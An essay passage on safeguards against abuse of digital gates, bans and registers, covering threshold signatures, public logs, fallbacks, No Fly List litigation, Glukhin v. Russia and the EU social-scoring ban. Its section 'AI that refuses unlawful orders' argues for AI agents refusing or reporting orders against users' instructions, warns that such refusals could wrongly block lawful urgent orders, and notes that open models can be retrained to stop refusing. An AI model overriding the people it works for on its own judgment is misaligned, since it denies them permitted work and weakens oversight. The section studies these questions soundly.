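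Parliament passed a law the next month that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse an offence. But the law also legalised a use that the government had earlier ruled out. When Singapore shut the system down in 2023, officials said they had deleted the data, except for records from a murder case.

With the Apple–Google design, the Singapore police would have found only random numbers on a suspect's phone. The design also gave health officials much less information about where infections were spreading. Even so, Chris Wymant and other epidemiologists estimated that the app for England and Wales, which used this design, prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 cases in its first three months.

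The same approach could apply to geofences. Moscow's Amina app could check a worker's position on the phone and report only whether it was inside the city, rather than sending a complete location history. The worker would still lose their registration if the phone stopped reporting.

Apple and Google did not let contact-tracing apps with central databases use Bluetooth freely in the background, which helped persuade Britain to abandon its own centralised app in June 2020. The two companies had overruled an elected government to protect privacy, but they could just as easily have changed the design to weaken privacy. A state that controls the phone's operating system could do that without their agreement.

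### Five keys for one ban

Privacy designs stop a ruler from identifying the people they want to refuse. Other designs make it harder to issue the refusal. For example, a gate could enforce only bans that carry valid signatures from three of five separate key-holders, such as a judge, an ombudsman, the police, the railway and a data protection authority.

A mathematical version splits a single signing key into five pieces. Suppose the key is 7. A program draws the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x² and gives the five holders its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points fix a curve of this kind, so holders 1, 3 and 5 can find its height at x = 0:

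12 × 15/8 − 34 × 5/4 + 72 × 3/8 = 22.5 − 42.5 + 27 = 7.

Two holders can draw such a curve through their points for any key they guess. Real systems use remainders, as in the coin example, so that two holders learn nothing about the key. These systems can also sign without assembling the full key, so that no one obtains a copy that would let them act alone.

The table shows how likely an abusive ban is to go through if each of five officials would independently agree to it with the probability on the left.

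| Chance that each official agrees | Any one of the five can impose a ban | Three of the five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 94% |

Requiring several officials to sign works very well while they are mostly willing to refuse, but gives almost no protection once they are afraid. The officials also need to be independent of one another. Five people were involved in turning the Henan depositors' health codes red, and requiring three of them to sign would have changed nothing, because they all answered to the same city leadership.

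Germany's Luca app shows that splitting keys between institutions can give weak protection even when the keyholders aren't acting out of fear. People used the app to check in at restaurants during the pandemic, and a guest list could be read only if both the restaurant and the local health office used their keys. In late 2021 police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. The health office pretended there had been an infection there, the restaurant released the data, and the police contacted 21 guests.

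Requiring several key-holders to sign a ban but only one to lift it would let people regain access faster. However, one corrupt or threatened key-holder could then lift a dangerous person's ban.

### Logs, expiry dates and doors that fail open

A public log would make secret bans harder. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry, so altering any entry would change the hash of every later one, and people who had saved the latest hash would notice. Web browsers already use such logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates that do not appear in them.

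Gates could likewise ignore any ban that was missing from the log. Each entry could give the authority, the legal ground, the expiry date and, instead of a name, a hash that only the banned person could recognise. A traveller could then tell a ban from a technical fault, and journalists could see that an epidemic office had banned 1,317 people in a few days. An operator might show journalists one log and the gates another, so outsiders in different places would have to compare hashes of the log regularly. The log would also preserve false entries, because it would not check whether they were true.

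Bans that expire by default end even if officials do nothing. They would also reduce the problems that out-of-date copies of Russia's draft register cause at the border. If each entry carried its own end date, every copy would drop it on the same day without needing an update.

Renewal has to take some work, or the operator will renew everything with one command. If 10,000 bans expire every 30 days and each renewal takes ten minutes, the authority needs about ten full-time staff. That would encourage it to drop weak cases, though a language model could now write 10,000 plausible justifications in an afternoon. If the operator does nothing, people regain access when a ban expires but lose it when a permit expires. Amina registration and single-use credentials both behave like expiring permits.

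A station barrier could open when it loses its connection, as a magnetic lock does when it loses power. The railway would lose some fares, and fare dodgers might learn to cut the cable, so a sensible design might open only after several minutes and alert staff. Opening on failure does little harm at a station or a food shop, but it would be unacceptable at a bank vault. The operator could change the setting with one software update, though passengers would find out at the next failure.

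### Research aimed at the watchers

Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want machine-learning researchers to work on protections of this kind. They propose three lines of research:

- Privacy preservation would include training methods that add random noise so that a model barely depends on any one person's data, and logs that attach a mathematical proof to each decision a model makes.
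- Formal interpretability would give courts a certified explanation of a decision, such as a guarantee that ethnicity could not have changed a score by more than a set amount.
- Adversarial tools would let people protect themselves, for example by altering photographs so that face recognition fails.

They acknowledge that noise makes models less accurate, that an operator acting in bad faith can publish only the flattering part of an explanation, and that tools that fool cameras shift the burden onto individuals and may provoke heavier surveillance. They answer the objection that the state will always win an arms race by arguing that cheap tools such as PGP, which encrypts email, and Tor, which hides what people do online, have helped citizens, and that even a modest drop in accuracy makes repression more expensive.

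That reply fits prediction and face recognition much better than the list-based bans that today's control points mostly rely on. Altering a photograph does not help a debtor whose identity number is on a Chinese court's register, and nobody needs a certified explanation when the rule is simply to block anyone on the list. For those systems, the logs are the most useful part of the agenda. Barez and colleagues also concede that determined authorities can force people to hand over data, outlaw the tools or ignore what an audit finds.

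### The case for keeping control

Police and banks have good reasons to resist many of these designs. In 1992 Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache described how a kidnapper could use blind signatures to collect an untraceable ransom. The kidnapper sends the bank a batch of blinded coins and tells it to publish the signatures in a newspaper. Only the kidnapper can unblind them, and no one has to pick up the ransom in person. Withdrawal limits make this much harder, but they also limit how much money ordinary users can hold.

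Ordinary fraud is a much more common problem. A bank that can trace a payment can sometimes stop it and refund a pensioner who has sent their savings to a swindler, whereas cash-like money is gone at once. The EDPS accepts that fraud investigators may need to link several uses of the same wallet, but suggests that they do so through a pseudonym and identify the person only if the suspicion holds up.

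Collecting three signatures might take too long to stop a parent from boarding a plane with an abducted child, and a published log could warn a terrorism suspect. To handle these cases, one officer could impose a ban that lasts 24 hours unless three key-holders extend it, and the log could reveal sensitive entries only after a few months. But each exception also creates an opportunity for abuse. A 24-hour ban, for example, is long enough to keep someone from a protest.

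The security argument is strongest for a few short, specific bans, which all of these designs allow. It is much weaker for keeping a permanent record of everybody's payments and journeys, or for letting one office ban thousands of people at once.

### Fallbacks the operator does not run

The key-holders, the log, the expiry dates and the opening barriers all depend on software, which a state that owns the whole system can replace. It can reprogram the gates to accept bans signed by a single ministry. Independent experts might detect the change, and courts might object to it, but the gates would enforce the bans in the meantime.

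Some ways round do not depend on the software that controls the gates. A banknote works even if the payer's account does not, a metal key opens a door that has lost its network connection, and a paper ticket with no name on it gets a passenger past an inspector. A government can remove these options, but it has to recall banknotes, close ticket offices or change locks, which takes months and inconveniences its own supporters. Nigeria's attempt to replace its banknotes led to queues, riots and a court order.

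Fixed costs alone can drive the decline of cash that Brett Scott describes, without any hostile act. If handling cash costs a shop €300 a month, that is 30 cents per purchase when customers make 1,000 cash purchases, but €6 when they make 50. Other fallbacks also decay when they are rarely used, as staff forget how to sell paper tickets and mechanical locks seize up. Fallbacks that handle a steady share of ordinary business stay in working order.

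Ordinary users who keep paying in cash also protect the people who have no alternative. If almost everyone buys tickets by phone, the police only need to watch the one counter that still sells them for cash.

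## Laws and institutions that let people challenge a refusal

A law can oblige a railway to keep its cash counter open, and it can give a refused passenger a way to get a ban lifted. The reservist at Krasnodar airport, whom a register wrongly listed as not having reported, would have needed all of these:

- notice of the ban before he travelled
- the reason for it
- the evidence, so that he could show which record was wrong
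- a reviewer with the power to correct the register and every copy of it
- a decision before his flight left
- permission to fly in the meantime, if the review took longer

He got only notice, and he got it at the passport desk.

Correcting mistakes quickly matters as much as avoiding them, because the number of people stuck under a mistaken ban at any moment equals the number of mistakes a year multiplied by the years each one takes to correct. If an agency makes 1,000 mistakes a year and corrects each in three days, about eight people are stuck at a time. If each correction takes nine years, about 9,000 are.

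### The No Fly List

Challenging a place on the US No Fly List can realistically take nine years. Airlines may not carry anyone on the list to, from, within or over the United States. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, adds people when it has "reasonable suspicion" that they pose a threat of committing certain terrorist acts, such as an attack on an aircraft. The airport check therefore matches passengers against a list of officials' predictions.

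Ten people whom airlines had turned away sued in 2010. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a later appeal ruling in the case, describes the complaints procedure of the time. A traveller wrote to the Department of Homeland Security, the Screening Center reviewed its own decision, and the traveller received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied the listing. In June 2014, in *Latif v. Holder*, Judge Anna Brown called this procedure "wholly ineffective" and far short of what the constitution requires, according to the legal publication Lawfare. She left the government to design a better one, which the U.S. Department of Justice described in its *Notice Regarding Revisions to DHS TRIP Procedures* (2015).

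| What a traveller needs | Before 2015 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | A letter, but only for "U.S. persons" who have tried to board a flight |
| Reasons | None | The criterion that officials applied |
| Evidence | None | An unclassified summary, if officials think it safe to give one |
| Reviewer | The centre that made the listing | The head of the airport security agency (TSA), then an appeal court |
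| Relief while waiting | None | None |

The notice set no deadline for any step. In its *Opinion and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon accepted that the new procedure met most of the 2014 requirements in principle.

By then the government had told several of the people suing that they were not on the list. Four of those still on it, all American citizens, pursued their appeals to the end. The government gave three of them fairly detailed accusations, such as having trained with militants in Somalia. It told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a 2010 trip to Yemen, and a judge saw the rest in secret. None of the four submitted evidence to rebut the claims, though this would have been hard for the fourth, who did not know what had caused the concerns.

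The appeal court ruled against them in October 2019. It stressed that nobody had proved the accusations, but found the procedure fair enough given the security interests. According to the ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented them, the four had never been charged with a crime and had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

The redesign also moved challenges to the TSA's final decisions from trial courts to appeal courts. The travel-rights site Papers, Please! (2019) objected that appeal judges review only a file the TSA compiled itself, so no court hears witnesses. That matters because files can contain errors. In a separate case, an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student, on the list by filling in a form wrongly. The record stood uncorrected for almost nine years, according to Lawfare.

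A government can also avoid a ruling by lifting the ban. Yonas Fikre, an American from Portland, says that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he informed on his mosque. He refused, and says that the United Arab Emirates then held him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013. Three years later the government removed him from the list and argued that there was nothing left to decide.

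In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List continue. The trial court had sided with the government twice, and the appeal court had reversed it both times. The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on the information it then had, but that promise did not rule out relisting him if he did similar things again.

After almost eleven years, Fikre had won only the right to continue suing. In June 2025 a judge let his personal claims proceed but dismissed his challenge to the list as a whole. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* still listed no relief in mid-2026. His case has helped others, though. In August 2025 Judge Rushing (2025) and an appeal panel revived a suit by Saadiq Long, an air force veteran whom the government had also delisted while his case was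 pending. Long says he lost credentials he needed to work as a truck driver because of his place on the wider terrorist watchlist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran's Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025).

The lawsuits forced the government to tell people they were on the list, and several people got off it after suing. But this took independent judges and years of work by determined lawyers, so it would not have helped a traveller with a flight the following week.

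### The EU's ban on social scoring

A law can also forbid a whole kind of system, so that people don't have to fight it one refusal at a time. The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. It prohibits selling or using AI that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of these:

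- worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
- treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity"

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a city that rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people who return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. Adding a human reviewer does not make such a system legal if the score is still important enough to the decision. A bank may score borrowers on their income and debts, and a company may look for fraud in its customers' transactions. The guidelines are not binding (Pingen 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so courts could read the ban differently.

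Another of the Commission's examples is a government that rates citizens on their social life, their shopping and whether they pay bills on time, and makes travel harder for those with low scores. This closely resembles the national score that many people wrongly believe China has. The ban would probably not cover the system China actually uses to keep debtors off planes, which checks names against a list of people who disobeyed a court. That check involves no score and does not count as AI under the Act's definition. China's ratings of companies would mostly fall outside the ban too, because it protects people rather than companies.

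Xinjiang's platform is a much better match, since it judged people by things like their electricity use and which door they used. But much of it ran on simple rules written by officials, which may not count as AI, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. A European government that built something similar could make both arguments. Each member state also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

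The Act works alongside the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* connects that law with the Act's scoring ban. In 2023 the EU's top court applied the right to a German credit agency's score, because lenders relied on the score so heavily that it effectively determined their decisions.

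### Merged databases and powers that expire

Keeping databases apart makes it slower to repurpose the data in them. European law generally forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but parliaments can pass laws that make exceptions. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, mainly because outsiders could not check how it worked. Poland abandoned a system for sorting unemployed people after its constitutional court ruled against the system.

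American courts have lately been less consistent. A 1974 privacy law restricts the sharing of federal records but lets officials see records they need for their work. Justia's *Government & Administrative Law Opinion Summaries* describe how teachers' unions and others invoked it in 2025 against the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff had gained broad access to agencies' computer systems. An appeals court sided with the government that August.

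The Department of Homeland Security also expanded a database built to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits, so that states could use it to check voters' citizenship. In September 2026 the Supreme Court let the government restore the expanded version before the midterm elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*. The next month a federal judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' voter records to compare with immigration databases. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that the judge relied on the purpose of voting laws, so the same reasoning would not protect bank or travel records. Late rulings are also weak remedies because agencies may already have copied the data.

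Registers of algorithms can help the public or only the state, depending on who reads the filings. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, China has required major online platforms since 2022 to file details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. This requirement gives the regulator more control over the platforms but gives users no way to challenge anything.

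A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Congress let Section 215 of the Patriot Act, once the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, expire in 2020. Canada's Emergencies Act limits an emergency to 30 days unless it is renewed, and requires a public inquiry afterwards. Courts later ruled that the government had wrongly invoked the Act against the Ottawa protesters. Without the required inquiry, there might have been no official account of how bank accounts were frozen during that emergency.

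More often, lawmakers renew temporary powers. For the Paris Olympics, France let police test software that spots abandoned bags and crowd surges in camera footage. The trial was due to end in March 2025, but Parliament voted to extend it by two years. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill, and the government then put it into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Moscow's Amina app is due to end in 2029, but Russian officials are already discussing how to expand it nationwide.

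### Rights to cash and to a human counter

Several countries have recently given cash legal protection. In 2024 Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in shops. Since January 2026 Australian fuel stations and grocery shops have had to accept cash for in-person purchases of up to A$500 between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., though most small businesses are exempt. Someone with a frozen account could therefore buy food and petrol with cash at a large chain, but could not count on buying a train ticket that way.

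Swiss voters chose in March 2026 to put the supply of cash into the constitution. The amendment obliges the central bank to keep providing notes and coins, which would help prevent a shortage like Nigeria's. It does not oblige shops to accept them, so refusals could still make cash useless.

Hungary's parliament added a right to pay in cash to the constitution in April 2025. The same amendment strengthened the legal basis for banning Pride marches, and a law passed a month earlier let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events. A government can protect people's ability to avoid digital payments while making it harder for them to protest anonymously.

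Rights to non-digital service are newer. In 2023 the Swiss canton of Geneva voted overwhelmingly for a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. In September 2025 Swiss voters approved a national electronic identity by only 50.4% to 49.6%. It is voluntary, and anyone who accepts it for in-person checks must also accept a physical document. The EU's digital identity wallet law similarly forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use the wallet. A 2025 Chinese rule forbids making face recognition the only means of entry. It protects people from that kind of check, but not from a refusal that carries over to other checks.

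Malaysia's MyDigital ID illustrates why calling a scheme voluntary is not enough. It lets people prove who they are online with a single government-verified login. Liang (2026), in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID*, describes it as becoming essential to more services, which raises questions about how voluntary it is, while technical problems test public trust.

A shared login can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. Each agency saves money by dropping its old login, and each can say that its service is only one of many. Suppose someone uses 12 services, and each has an independent 10% chance every year of dropping its alternative. After three years, the chance that all 12 still offer one is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. If the shared login then fails, or an official blocks the person's identity, they lose access to several services at once. Unlike a promise that nobody has to enrol,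 a rule that binds each service to keep an alternative prevents this.

### The man with the cardboard figure

Moscow began adding live face recognition to its street cameras in 2017 and installed cameras with it in the metro in 2018, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). By September 2020, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live face recognition.

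On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom police had arrested for repeatedly breaking the rules on protests. Glukhin used a banner on the figure to complain that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. Police monitoring the internet found pictures on the messaging app Telegram. The pictures did not include Glukhin's name, but the police identified him in less than two days. They also collected footage from station cameras. On 30 August they arrested him in the metro, and he says officers told him the face-recognition cameras had found him.

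Russian law let one person protest without notifying the authorities, unless the protester used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283). He lost his appeal that October and applied to the European court in January 2020.

He had trouble proving that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The government told the court that he was not on any wanted list, but OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, reports that the authorities had said he was. When the judges asked whether the police had used the technology, the government did not reply, and the judges accepted that the police had used it. If the judges had required documents as proof, Russia could have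 won by not keeping any.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. It concluded that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society under the rule of law. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the ruling does not ban face recognition but requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use.

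By then Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which it left on 16 September 2022. The court could still rule because the events came before that date, but Russia had already passed a law against carrying out new judgments. By August 2023 monitors knew of at least 595 cases in which the Russian authorities had used face recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. The police were still searching the metro for listed people in August 2026, when they arrested about 140 foreigners there.

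The ruling may matter more in countries that are still members. Hungary's law on banned events looks hard to reconcile with the ruling, since the law allows face recognition for the minor offence of attending a peaceful march. A very large crowd attended Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the ban, and the police then announced that they would not pursue participants. The size of the crowd probably influenced that decision more than the Strasbourg court did.

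### Which protections outlast a hostile government

Legal protections depend on a government that obeys the law, and the fear of lock-in is about governments that don't.

| Protection | Under an accountable government | Under a hostile one |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, reasons and court review | Works, often slowly | Lasts until the ruler replaces or ignores the judges |
| International court | Often brings compensation and some reform | Ends when the state leaves |
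| Ban on social scoring | Stops scores but not lists | Officials cite national security, or parliament repeals it |
| Separate databases | Works if courts act before the data moves | Merging takes time, but may be impossible to undo |
| Sunset clause | Forces a debate | Parliament renews the power without one |
| Right to cash or a human counter | Works if the law binds each shop and service | Repeal takes a day, but notes, tills and counters remain for months |
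| Keys split among several offices | Stops one office acting alone | Lasts until the ruler controls enough of the offices |

Protections last longest when they keep physical things in place, such as banknotes and staffed counters. A government needs time to remove these, and the delay has political value because everyone can see what the government is doing while people can still meet and pay each other.

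Few governments turn hostile suddenly, so protections that fail against a dictator can still be useful before one has full control. A leader who wants to stay in power has to defeat the courts, the regulator and the expiry dates one at a time, and could lose an election in the process. Notice and court review are therefore worth having, even though they did nothing for Glukhin in Moscow.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

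As software replaces the officials who might have refused an order, some people want the software to be able to refuse. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instead uses legitimacy as the test, asking Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

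The proposal would work best against officials who exceed their authority. The five people behind the Henan red codes had no permission and broke the province's rules. An AI agent running the health code could have asked for the legal ground, found none, and reported the order to someone higher up. The same agent would enforce every exit ban in Russia's military draft register, because parliament has made them lawful, and it would have enforced South Africa's pass laws for the same reason.

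If an agent is to refuse unlawful orders, somebody has to decide which law counts. If the government decides, the agent offers no protection against a government that writes bad laws. If the developer decides, a private and perhaps foreign company gains a veto over elected governments, and could wrongly block an urgent but lawful order, such as a quarantine. Courts are the most defensible choice where they are independent, but the No Fly List cases show how long a final ruling can take. In the meantime, an agent could refuse only the clearest violations, and record doubtful orders and send them to a judge.

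AI refusals are also less varied than human ones. Among 500 officials, someone may refuse, but if a single model does all the work, every copy will probably reach the same conclusion, so the model's training decides whether the whole order succeeds. A ruler can also try several suppliers. If five suppliers' models would each refuse an abusive order 90% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Anyone can also retrain an openly published model to stop refusing. Law-following AI could therefore be a serious obstacle to a small group planning a sudden coup with the systems it already has, but a much smaller one to a government with years to prepare. It would not affect a station barrier that checks a list, since the barrier exercises no judgement.

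### Controls on sellers and buyers

A hostile ruler cannot repeal export controls that another state enforces. Since 2021 EU companies have needed a licence to export surveillance technology if they know the buyer intends to use it for internal repression. In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies over their role in Xinjiang. But the EU's AI Act bans social scoring only within the EU, so a European company could still build a scoring system for a government elsewhere unless the export rules stopped it.

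Export controls probably slow governments down more than they stop them. Autocracies can buy from China, and China makes most of what it needs itself. A ticket ban requires only a database and a network connection, which no export rule could realistically cover. Controls have more effect on equipment that depends on a foreign supplier for parts and updates, though even this equipment keeps working for a while after the supplier leaves.

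Procurement rules work in accountable states. In 2020 Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms that require sellers of algorithms to explain how the algorithms work. A city buying station gates could also demand the right to audit the software, move its data elsewhere and switch the system off without paying a penalty. These terms would make it cheaper for a later government to abandon the system, and so reduce the pressure to keep it simply because it cost billions.

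### When strict rules block useful services

Agencies that share data can pay people benefits they did not know they could claim, so a rule against all sharing would leave those people poorer. Banks stop a lot of fraud by refusing payments instantly, and they could not hold a hearing about each refusal. Shops have to pay to handle cash even when few customers use it.

Narrower rules answer part of this. A benefits office can ask the tax office whether a family's income is below a limit and receive a yes or no, without copying the family's tax file. How much procedure a refusal deserves should depend on what it costs the person. In the No Fly List case, Fisher weighed the traveller's interests, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interests. As a rough formula, an extra check is worth adding when

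(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances that a refusal is wrong without and with the check, L is what a wrong refusal costs the person, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose a phone call to the customer costs €5 and cuts wrong refusals from 2% to 0.5%. For a flight whose loss would cost the traveller €1,000, the call saves €15 on average, so it is worth making. For groceries that the customer can buy with cash instead, the loss may be €1, and the call saves 1.5 cents.

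A fallback reduces L, so a service that leaves people another way to pay or travel can safely use quicker, rougher checks. A right to cash is therefore a cheap, partial substitute for appeals procedures. But the formula undervalues refusals with a political aim. If a railway turns away 1,000 people on their way to a demonstration, the formula includes each person's lost weekend trip but not the effect on the demonstration.
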